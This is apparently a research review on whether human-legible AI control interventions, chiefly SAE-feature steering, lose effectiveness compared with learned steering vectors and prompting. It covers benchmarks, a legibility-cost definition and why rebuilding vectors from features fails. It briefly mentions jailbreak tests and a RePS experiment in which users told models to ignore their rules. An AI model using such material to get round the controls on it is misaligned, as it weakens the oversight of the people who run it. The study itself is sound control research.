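# Does making an AI control intervention human-legible make it less effective?

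## What a human-legible intervention is and how its cost is measured

An AI control intervention is a deliberate change to an AI system that makes it behave differently. The change can be to the system's internal numbers, its architecture, the signal that trains it, or its outputs. Some interventions consist of parts that a person can read and check, while others work through numbers that nobody has described. Readable interventions let engineers and auditors see what they have changed, but many people expect them to be less effective. Adebayo (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, disputes the common view that interpretability is "a tax on capability". Whether readability makes an intervention less effective depends a good deal on how one defines "readable" and "effective".

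Four kinds of intervention are common. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour in a particular way. For example, a shop whose chatbot sounds curt might add a "politeness" vector while the chatbot generates its replies. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them. A bird-identification CBM would estimate beak shape and wing colour from a photograph and use those estimates to name the species, so a user could correct the wing colour and see the species change. How far this can work depends on concept completeness, which is how much of the relevant information in the photograph the named concepts capture. A reward model scores outputs so that developers can train or select another model to score higher. The developers of an email assistant might use one to grade draft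 replies, then train the assistant to write replies like those with high grades. A filter checks outputs and blocks some of them. A school's homework helper might use one to withhold any reply that contains a home address.

Each of these comes in a readable and an unrestricted form. The steering vector can come from a list of labelled directions, or it can be whatever direction the training examples produce. The bird app can identify named concepts and use them to predict the species, or it can predict the species directly from pixels. A reward model can add up separate scores for accuracy, brevity and courtesy with visible weights, or it can be a network that turns a draft into a single number. A filter can apply written rules, or it can be a classifier trained on many examples of replies to block.

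### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026), and computes with them to produce more words. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and after each layer every token has its own list. Llama 2 7B Chat, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so each list can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of moving the point by changing all the numbers at once in fixed proportions. Much of the research on steering relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions.

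Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, sets out one recipe for a steering vector, contrastive activation addition. Suppose the target is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The engineer collects prompts that each have two possible answers, one sycophantic and one not, runs the model on both, and records the activations $h^+$ and $h^-$ at a chosen layer. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over the $N$ prompts gives the vector:

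$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The engineer rescales $v$ to a standard length and then, while the model writes, replaces each activation $x$ at that layer with $x + \alpha v$. The size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes away from sycophancy. A person chooses the examples from which $v$ is computed, but nobody has to interpret $v$ at any step.

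A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It finds a large stock of directions first, and people work out afterwards what they mean. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for every direction $d_i$ in a dictionary, setting any negative value to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum:

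$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million directions, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, and whatever the SAE fails to rebuild has no label.

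Researchers call each dictionary direction a feature. After training, a feature has a number but no name. Usually a second language model reads the passages on which the feature is most active and names it with a phrase that fits them. Templeton and colleagues also had a model rate how well roughly a thousand activations of a feature matched its proposed description. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead used the tags that people give posts on the Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". A feature can be labeled with the tag whose posts it picks out most exactly. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes the ideal feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of one concept.

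To steer with a feature, an engineer clamps it, meaning that they fix its strength at a chosen value $\alpha$. In the procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen follow, the engineer first sets aside the leftover $x - \hat{x}$, then changes the one strength, decodes, and adds the leftover back. Working through the algebra, everything cancels except

$$x' = x + \left(\alpha - f_i(x)\right) d_i .$$

So feature steering also adds a vector. Unlike in the contrastive recipe, the vector's direction must come from the dictionary, and its size depends on how active the feature already was.

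### What counts as legible

A legible component is a part of an intervention with a plain-language description that a person can check against what the part does. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a related idea more strictly and formally. A function is interpretable to a reader if running it and translating its output into human terms always gives the same answer as translating its inputs into human terms and reasoning from them unaided. In the paper's toy example, the objects are coloured digits, the translated inputs are "one" and "red", and the output is "even", so anyone who knows basic arithmetic can predict it.

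Legibility depends on the reader and comes in degrees, because a reader's predictions about an intervention may match the model's behavior on some inputs and not on others. Nobody can check every input, since even a grid of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible configurations, about $10^{30}$. Researchers therefore test a sample. For example, the reader predicts that raising a certain feature will make the model talk about bridges, somebody raises it on a few hundred prompts, and they compare the results with the prediction.

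People often consider an intervention legible because it has a name. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, observe that people usually describe a steering vector's effect by the data used to build it. A vector built from honest and dishonest answers, for example, is called the "honesty" vector. That name describes what its builder wanted it to capture and is no evidence about what the vector contains.

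Named parts make an intervention more legible, but they don't guarantee that a person will understand it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) uses "decomposability" for the property that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree covers patients whose blood pressure exceeds some threshold. The paper also notes that a rule list can be too long to follow even for a reader who understands each rule, and may be less transparent overall than a compact neural network. In its example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so someone could read a positive weight correctly and still wrongly conclude that vaccination causes flu. Having few parts isn't enough either, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note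 in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that nobody would find an image classifier interpretable merely because it used only a few pixels.

A legible description can still be inaccurate, since a description that a person can check may turn out to be false. If a feature labelled "bridges" makes a model talk about tunnels, the label is wrong, but its legibility lets someone discover the error. This distinction matters when measuring how much legibility reduces effectiveness, because a method that steers badly with wrong labels might steer well with correct ones.

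A label used for an intervention also needs evidence of what the feature causes, since the engineer will change the feature and not just watch it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that an automatic description is typically scored on how well it predicts when a feature is active, which leaves the feature's causal role unconfirmed. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes building labels partly from the tokens that become more likely when the feature is stimulated. A later version of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), gives an example of a causal test, using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation in a context where it was inactive, the model began to identify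 itself as the bridge.

A single learned direction can be hard to classify as legible or not. Suppose an engineer builds a vector by averaging over two contrasting sets of answers, calls it "honesty", and finds that adding it makes a model's answers more honest. Counting honest answers tests whether the intervention works, not whether it is legible. If passing that test were enough, every successful intervention with an apt name would be legible, and legibility could hardly make an intervention less effective. A legible description has to tell a reader something about the component beyond its success at its intended job. The label "honesty" doesn't, because it leaves out whatever else separated the two sets of answers, perhaps their length or a habit of hedging, which the average also keeps.

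More behavioural testing would not necessarily settle the matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue as follows. For a small push, adding $\alpha v$ changes the model's output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each score to each activation number. Take any direction $v_0$ for which $J v_0 = 0$. Then

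$$J(v + v_0) = Jv ,$$

so $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$ despite pointing elsewhere. If one such $v_0$ exists there are infinitely many, and "honesty" fits all the resulting vectors equally well. The argument has limits: it holds only while the linear approximation does, and $J$ varies from prompt to prompt, so a $v_0$ with no effect on one prompt may have some on another. Still, it is a good reason not to infer the content of a direction from its success. On the definition above, the "honesty" vector is an unrestricted intervention with a convenient name. (The argument applies to SAE features too. A legible feature supports the claim that raising this part has this effect, and not the claim that the concept lives there and nowhere else.)

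Further work could make the vector human-legible. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steering with each of a set of basis vectors separately, then having a language model compare the steered and unsteered replies to infer what each vector represents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction, and anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe an activation in prose and score the description by how well a second model can reconstruct the activation from it. These descriptions can be wrong. One wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the original text.

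### Effectiveness and legibility cost

An intervention is effective if it succeeds on the target behaviour without doing much damage elsewhere. For example, a vector that makes a model mention coffee is useless if its replies contain only the word "coffee". Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, therefore measure both how often an edit brings the intended topic into the text and whether the text stays grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, test more broadly, adding mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training). Steering can also change behaviours it wasn't meant to affect, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tracks such changes across 67 behaviours.

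Some benchmarks fold all this into one number. AxBench, a widely used test of steering methods, rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$), and takes the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

with a score of zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. The measure is convenient, but two methods can reach the same score with quite different mixtures of success and damage.

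Increasing the intervention strength $\alpha$ may produce more of the target behaviour but also more damage, so comparing methods at a single setting can make either one look better than it is. Using the same $\alpha$ for both methods doesn't solve this because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, $\alpha$ has to be tuned separately for each method and model. Yang and colleagues compare methods over a range of strengths. Raj instead sets a limit on capability loss (1, 3 or 5 percentage points) and picks the strength with the greatest behavioural gain within that limit. As a precaution, even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy has to stay within the limit on each of three capability tests. Raj then freezes the setting and measures it again on fresh data.

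A budget is what the definition of legibility cost needs. The cost is the effectiveness of the best unrestricted intervention minus that of the best one limited to legible components, at equal side effects. If $S(\varepsilon)$ is the highest success rate a method reaches with side effects no greater than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{legibility cost}(\varepsilon) = S_{\text{unrestricted}}(\varepsilon) - S_{\text{legible}}(\varepsilon).$$

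Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Method and setting | Success on target | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, full strength | 80% | 3 points |
| Legible | 72% | 1 point |
| Unrestricted, held to the legible method's loss | 70% | 1 point |

When both methods are held to a 1-point loss from side effects, the legible one reaches 72% and the unrestricted one 70%, so legibility raises the score by 2 points. The top two rows show the unrestricted method 8 points ahead, but it reached 80% partly by doing three times the damage. If both methods were allowed a 3-point loss, the answer could differ. If the legible method cannot get past 72% however hard it is pushed, legibility lowers the score by 8 points at that limit. A figure for the effect of legibility is therefore incomplete without the limit on side effects. Side effects are also equal only on the tests that were run,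 which is why Raj adds school mathematics and text prediction, neither of which was used to choose the setting.

The cost of legibility can be negative, because restricting a search to meaningful parts can keep it from fitting accidents of the training examples. Rudin and colleagues write interpretable modelling as the usual search for the model with the lowest error, subject to an added constraint. A constraint can only remove options, so the cost could never fall below zero if the unrestricted search included every legible option and always found the best one. But real searches run on limited data, and engineers judge the result on new cases. The cost can also be close to zero because many different models may come within a small margin of the best (statisticians call them the Rashomon set), and one of them may be legible.

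### Three kinds of comparison

A like-for-like comparison tests the same mechanism, data and model with and without the legibility restriction. For steering, that could mean using one set of examples to find the best direction of any kind and then the best labelled feature, at the same layer and within the same budget. Of the three designs, this is the only one that directly measures how much the legibility restriction reduces effectiveness. The comparison is easily confounded. If the unrestricted vector is trained on hundreds of examples of the target while somebody picks the feature from a list by its label alone, the gap includes the value of the examples. Even a clean result applies only to one dictionary with one set of labels, so it cannot show whether a better dictionary would close the gap.

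Cross-method comparisons put a legible method against a different kind of method, such as feature steering against prompting. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, compared SAEs and other readable methods with steering vectors and plain prompting, using ten simple topics, among them chess, coffee and snow, and 210 open-ended prompts. Such comparisons are useful to someone choosing a tool, but they are weak evidence about legibility because the methods differ in so many other ways. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. A prompt is also plain language, so when feature steering does worse than prompting, it does worse than an instruction that anyone can read, even if nobody can read how the model carries it out.

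A correlation study tests whether the more interpretable methods or components in a group of legible ones work better. This can help an engineer choose among SAEs, but it doesn't measure the legibility cost, because the group contains no unrestricted method. For example, again with invented numbers, three SAEs might have features that steer successfully 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, with the more interpretable SAEs doing better. The correlation would be perfect, but if an unrestricted vector succeeded 75% of the time with the same side effects, the legibility cost would still be 15 percentage points. The correlation also may not show that interpretability helps, since better training could make an SAE's features both clearer and stronger.

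## Steering with labelled features compared with other ways of steering

The view that labelled features steer badly rests mainly on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared twelve ways of controlling two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SAE features did much worse than prompting and slightly worse than a plain averaged steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that features can steer about as well as fine-tuning if people pick and label them more carefully. The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, and neither directly measures how much effectiveness an intervention loses by being legible.

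### The AxBench scores

Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. Each concept was the label of a feature in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for these models, so every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of features. Methods that learn from examples got 144 per concept. Of these, 72 were replies containing the concept, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and 72 were ordinary replies from the Gemma model itself.

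The steered model then answers ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to calculate the score. A judge model gives each reply the three ratings described earlier (each 0, 1 or 2), and their harmonic mean is the reply's score.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring and published some rated replies. In one, they asked Gemma-2-9B how to say "good evening" in French while steering with a feature for alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency:

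$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{1}} = \frac{3}{2} = 1.5$$

When steered with a "China" feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The reply scored 2 for the concept but 0 for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

A reply therefore scores either 0 or somewhere from 1 to 2. SAE features averaged 0.165, so at most 16.5% of their replies scored above 0. The rest failed outright on at least one of the three ratings.

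| Method | What it changes | Average score | Win rate against SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | The weights, through a small trained add-on | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference-in-means | Activations, along one averaged direction | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | Activations, along one labelled direction | 0.165 | – |
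| Linear probe | Activations, along one direction trained to detect the concept | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a second model, before the user's request. Difference-in-means essentially applies the contrastive recipe from the previous section to replies with and without the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also produces a single direction, but they train it both to detect the concept and to make the model write replies like the examples.

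### How much of the gap concerns legibility

Prompting beat SAE features by 0.729, the gap people usually cite. That gap compares two different kinds of method, and prompting also beat difference-in-means, whose vector nobody can read, by nearly as much. Comparing difference-in-means with SAE features is the closer test of legibility, because both methods add one vector at the same layer and get the same search over strengths. Difference-in-means led by 0.074, about a tenth of prompting's lead over SAE features. Its lead was larger at the earlier layer of each model (0.120 and 0.131) than at the later layer (0.027 and 0.018).

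Even the 0.074 gap reflects more than legibility. Difference-in-means had 144 examples of each concept, while the SAE feature had only its label. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the SAE's average score fell slightly, to 0.157. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that picking features by their effect on the output works better in three models. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues also had to use SAEs trained on the base model, since none existed for the chat version they steered. They attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the score reflects the labelling at least as much as the feature.

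However, the legibility cost compares the legible method with the *best* unrestricted one, and difference-in-means is not the best. ReFT-r1 also produces one vector that engineers add to activations, and it scores 0.378 higher than SAE features. It counts as unrestricted because its name, like that of the "honesty" vector in the previous section, comes only from its training examples. But unrestricted methods are not always more effective. AxBench included six kinds of unrestricted single direction, and four of them did worse than the SAE features.

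What seems to matter a great deal is how engineers train the direction. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained single vectors on the same concepts with an objective they call RePS. It uses pairs of replies to the same instruction $x$: one reply $y^c$ that contains the concept and one reply $y$ that doesn't. Training raises the quantity

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^{c}|}\log p_v(y^{c}\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y\mid x),$$

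where $p_v$ is the model's probability for a reply when the vector is present, $|y|$ is the reply's length in tokens, and $\beta$ gives extra weight to replies that the unsteered model finds unlikely. A second term rewards the opposite preference when the direction is removed from the activations. Averaged over the four AxBench sites, RePS vectors score 0.72. Vectors trained simply to make the example replies more likely score 0.65, and vectors trained with an older preference objective score 0.19.

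All three are single vectors, tested on the same concepts. AxBench had also tested a vector trained to make the example replies more likely, which scored 0.026. The later team raised that to 0.65, largely by varying the vector's strength during training and retuning the settings. Since such changes can affect scores this much, it is hard to conclude much from a difference of 0.074. The RePS score is about 0.55 higher than the SAE score, but that would also be a poor estimate of how much legibility reduces effectiveness, because nobody trained the SAE features to steer.

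### Comparisons that labelled directions sometimes win

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. Xie used the same examples to compute an average-difference vector and to pick a single SAE feature, both at the same layer of the same model. The feature had to be highly active on prompts containing an instruction, such as "answer in lower case", but not on the same prompts without it. Xie then removed the instruction from the prompts and steered the model.

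| Task | Average-difference vector | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| JSON format | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Upper case | 65.5% | 81.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K), 2B model | 13.0% | 18.9% |
| School maths (GSM8K), 9B model | 58.7% | 52.2% |

The two methods performed about equally on replies in ten languages. On three other sets of maths problems, the feature worked better with both models. So restricting the choice to dictionary directions reduced performance a lot on one task and only a little on others, and improved it on several.

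It would be a mistake to call all of these wins for legibility, though. The feature that produced upper-case text carried a label about rules and conditions in user agreements, and the labels of the lower-case features had to do with things like audio and punctuation. Nobody reading them would have predicted the effect. On the JSON task the labels did fit, since all three candidate features had descriptions related to JSON, and there the restriction cost most. The best of them reached 43.9% and another reached zero. Xie's comparison therefore measures what it costs to be limited to an SAE's dictionary. The cost of being limited to the *correctly labelled* part of the dictionary could well be higher, at least on these tasks. (The maths gains are also modest in another sense. Starting the answer with the word "Since" did as much for the 2B model as the feature.)

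In an earlier comparison of steering methods by Bhalla and colleagues, legible directions beat unrestricted ones more clearly. They tested the logit lens, which reads an activation using the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. Each of its directions corresponds to a word or part of a word, so nobody has to guess the labels. They added a reverse step, so that raising the value for "yoga" in the lens changes the activation, and did the same for a variant called the tuned lens. On ten simple topics and four models with up to 8 billion parameters, steering with the two lenses put the topic in roughly 50% and 60% of replies while keeping coherence within one point of normal. SAE features, probes and contrastive steering vectors all did noticeably worse at that level of coherence, and prompting did better than all of these methods.

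Legibility seems to have made steering more effective there, but for a narrow kind of target. Success meant that a word such as "coffee" appeared within 30 tokens, and a lens direction acts almost directly on the word's probability. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use the logit lens to make the model write in French, and no steering method did consistently well across their three harder targets. They attribute the steering vectors' weakness to accidental patterns in the training sentences, and the SAEs' weakness to noisy labels, such as a feature labelled as references to coffee that responded to beans in general. Their SAE procedure also replaced each activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which does some damage before any steering starts. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by adding back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

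### Better-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels, matching features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. For each post, they computed the fraction of tokens on which a feature was active and predicted the tag if that fraction exceeded a threshold. They scored the predictions against the real tags with a version of the F1 score, which is high when a feature fires on most posts with the tag and few without it. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little measured effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They repeated this for 11 forums, from cooking to physics, at two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

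On several forums, the selected features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, around 0.6 for this model. This was more than three times the AxBench score for SAE features. Prompting still steered better than the selected features did.

Several things changed at once, and they don't all matter equally:

- **Strength.** Jørgensen and Hansen tune the strength for each feature and describe AxBench as using one strength for all of them. But Wu, Arora and colleagues write that they chose it separately for every concept, so this probably explains little. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly the AxBench result, which also points away from tuning.
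- **Concepts.** Tags like "baseball" are simpler than many machine-written labels. Prompting scores rose too, and Jørgensen and Hansen think the simpler labels are the likely reason. They took the LoRA score from AxBench without rerunning LoRA on the tags, where it might also have risen.
- **Selection.** They kept only the best-matched pairs, from dictionaries of about 131,000 features. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain comes from choosing better features and only part from naming them better.

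The borrowed LoRA score is the weakest part of this comparison, because AxBench scores vary so much with the concepts and set-up. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran LoRA on ten AxBench concepts in the same 9B model and got 1.52, where AxBench had reported about 0.6. Difference-in-means rose from 0.32 to 1.06 at the same layer, and even the unsteered model scored 0.50 in their set-up. A feature that scores 0.6 on one list of concepts may therefore score far below LoRA on that same list.

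Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with only one other method on their own concepts, which was prompting. The features nearly matched prompting on the concept rating but remained behind on the overall score, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the instruction. This is good evidence that some labels name what a feature does. It doesn't show how much effectiveness is lost by requiring legibility, because they didn't build an unrestricted vector for the same concepts. They also report that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

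### Concepts without a good feature

Jørgensen and Hansen start from features and keep those with a good label. An engineer usually starts from a behaviour, and some behaviours that people want to control presumably have no matching feature. AxBench doesn't test this case either, because its concepts are feature labels.

Xie found such a case with instructions to include or avoid a particular word. The ten most active features were almost identical with and without the instruction, so Xie had no distinct feature to select. An engineer in this position can settle for a neighbouring feature or combine several. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features improves steering. Otherwise the engineer has to use an unrestricted vector or a prompt.

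Behaviours with no usable labelled feature can account for most of the average loss in effectiveness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted vector succeeds 70% of the time on each of 100 behaviours. If 60 of them have a feature that works equally well and 40 have no usable feature, the success rate is unchanged for the 60 and 70 percentage points lower for the 40, an average loss of 28 points. A study that tested only the 60 would find no loss.

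Unrestricted vectors don't work on everything either. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built contrastive vectors for 38 datasets in six models and found that some behaviours responded much more than others. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})},$$

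where $\mu$ is the steering vector and the denominator adds up the spread of activations within the positive and negative examples. It correlated with steerability at 0.76. Where the ratio is low, an unrestricted vector may do little, and the lack of a labelled feature then costs little too.

### Damage to other abilities

Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "*controlled* damage of the subject model". In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured the damage done by Auto Steer, a commercial version from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a request such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples, and picks a small set of SAE features to adjust. They tried 14 requests on 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

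| Model and method | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

The losses in accuracy are large. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational", accuracy fell to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. But prompting hardly changed the 70B model's behaviour, so the table compares a strong intervention with a very weak one. Sprejer and colleagues also tested only the default strength, and a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less. They didn't test an unrestricted vector, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the damage comes from using features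 or from changing activations at all.

Xu and colleagues give some reason to suspect the pushing. They separate a model's *preference* for a concept from its *utility*, meaning its ability to produce a coherent and relevant reply. For a pair of replies that differ only in the concept, let $a$ be the probability that the model gives to the reply with the concept and $b$ the probability that it gives to the reply without it. Then

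$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{a}{b}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{a+b}{1-(a+b)}.$$

As Xu and colleagues increased the strength of an intervention, preference rose roughly in a straight line and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on either side. Steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight edits all followed this pattern. Their explanation is that a strong intervention moves activations out of the region the model encountered in training, so its later layers no longer process them reliably.

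They tested no SAE features, but their account suggests that a feature would do more damage if its direction lined up poorly with the target. It would need a bigger push for the same effect, and a bigger push takes the activation further from those the model normally produces. On this view, requiring a label makes the damage worse only if it forces the engineer to use a direction that fits the target less well.

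The evidence on whether feature steering loses more capability than unrestricted steering *at equal effect* is indirect and mixed. In AxBench, ReFT-r1 gave the highest concept rating at any given level of instruction-following, which counts against features. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one trained without the sparsity penalty. Both reached the target about equally well, but the sparse one caused less movement towards or away from other classes in all three models tested. This comparison isolates the effect of sparsity but doesn't test the effect of labels.

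Features also did better in a speech experiment. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026), strong steering with SAE features produced a word error rate of 0.57%, against 2.86% for an unrestricted vector. Both methods used a high strength, but they may not have added the same amount of emotion. Even two features can need different strengths to produce the same effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a feature with many close neighbours that triggers refusals at a much lower strength than an isolated one. A direct answer would require comparing labelled features with well-trained vectors on the same capability tests, after tuning both to the same behavioural gain.

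### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In AxBench, the average prompting score rose from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE features stayed at about 0.16 and difference-in-means at about 0.24. Prompting's lead therefore grew with model size, but the gap between SAE features and difference-in-means, which is the one that bears on legibility, did not, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

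Llama 70B, tested by Sprejer and colleagues, is the largest open model in these feature-steering tests. It lost less accuracy than the 8B model, but they note that the default steering strength may have suited it better. They also cite a 2024 case study on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, which found unpredictable side effects and a loss of coherence at extreme settings. The RePS team tested unrestricted vectors on models up to Gemma-3-27B, where their vector scored 1.27 and prompting scored 1.55. They report no SAE scores for models larger than 9B.

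Prompting's lead may also depend on users cooperating. The RePS paper gave models 20 rules about what to keep out of their replies, then had users tell the models to ignore the rules. Replies were scored on whether they kept to the rules while staying fluent and relevant. On the 27B model, a prompt placed before the user's message scored 0.28, one placed after it scored 0.14, and the RePS vector scored 0.73. Users can tell a model to ignore a written instruction but have no such direct way to override a vector. A labelled feature might share that advantage, but the paper didn't test one.

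## Why labelled features can steer less well than learned directions

Labelled features and learned vectors both steer a model by adding a direction to its activations, so any difference in how well they steer has to come mostly from the choice of direction. An engineer might try to make a working vector legible by rewriting it as a sum of labelled features, but the rewritten vector often steers worse. Choosing features by their labels can also fail, because a label may describe something other than the feature's effect on the output.

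### Rebuilding a vector from features

The obvious way to rewrite a vector in terms of SAE features is to feed it to the SAE as if it were an activation, note which features become active, and steer with the vector rebuilt from them. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried this with task vectors. A task vector is an average of activations recorded while a model works through examples such as "hot → cold, big → small". Adding the vector from these examples makes the model give antonyms without seeing any examples. In Gemma 1 2B, the rebuilt vectors used more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and had noticeably less effect than the originals.

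Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give two reasons for results like this. Their main example is a vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), built from pairs of contrasting answers in Gemma 2 2B.

The first reason is that a steering vector doesn't look like the activations on which the SAE was trained. An SAE computes the strength of feature $i$ roughly as

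$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is a set of weights and $b_i$ is a fixed bias. A steering vector is a difference between activations and is much shorter than a normal activation, so the bias swamps the part that depends on the vector. To check this, Mayne and colleagues fed the SAE a vector of zeros. Its most active feature had a strength of 89.06, against 95.04 for the corrigibility vector, and the next had 35.94 against 36.34. Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, had the same two features at the top. Anyone who read these lists as explanations would have been reading the SAE's biases.

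Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem. Some components are present in activations whatever the text is about, and the biases offset them. In the direction of the top feature, for example, activations are normally very negative, and a bias of 86.2 brings the result back to about zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes this shared component, so the bias has nothing left to offset.

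The second reason is that SAE feature strengths can't be negative, while steering vectors work partly by reducing the activity of some features. Of the features active on either the positive or negative corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. For each of the seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most were more active on the negative examples.

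For example, suppose an SAE's dictionary has two features, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the steering vector is $(0.6, -0.8)$. Reconstructing the vector exactly requires weights of 0.6 on the first feature and −0.8 on the second. If weights can't be negative, the SAE's closest reconstruction is $(0.6, 0)$. The squared length falls from $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$ to 0.36, a loss of 64%.

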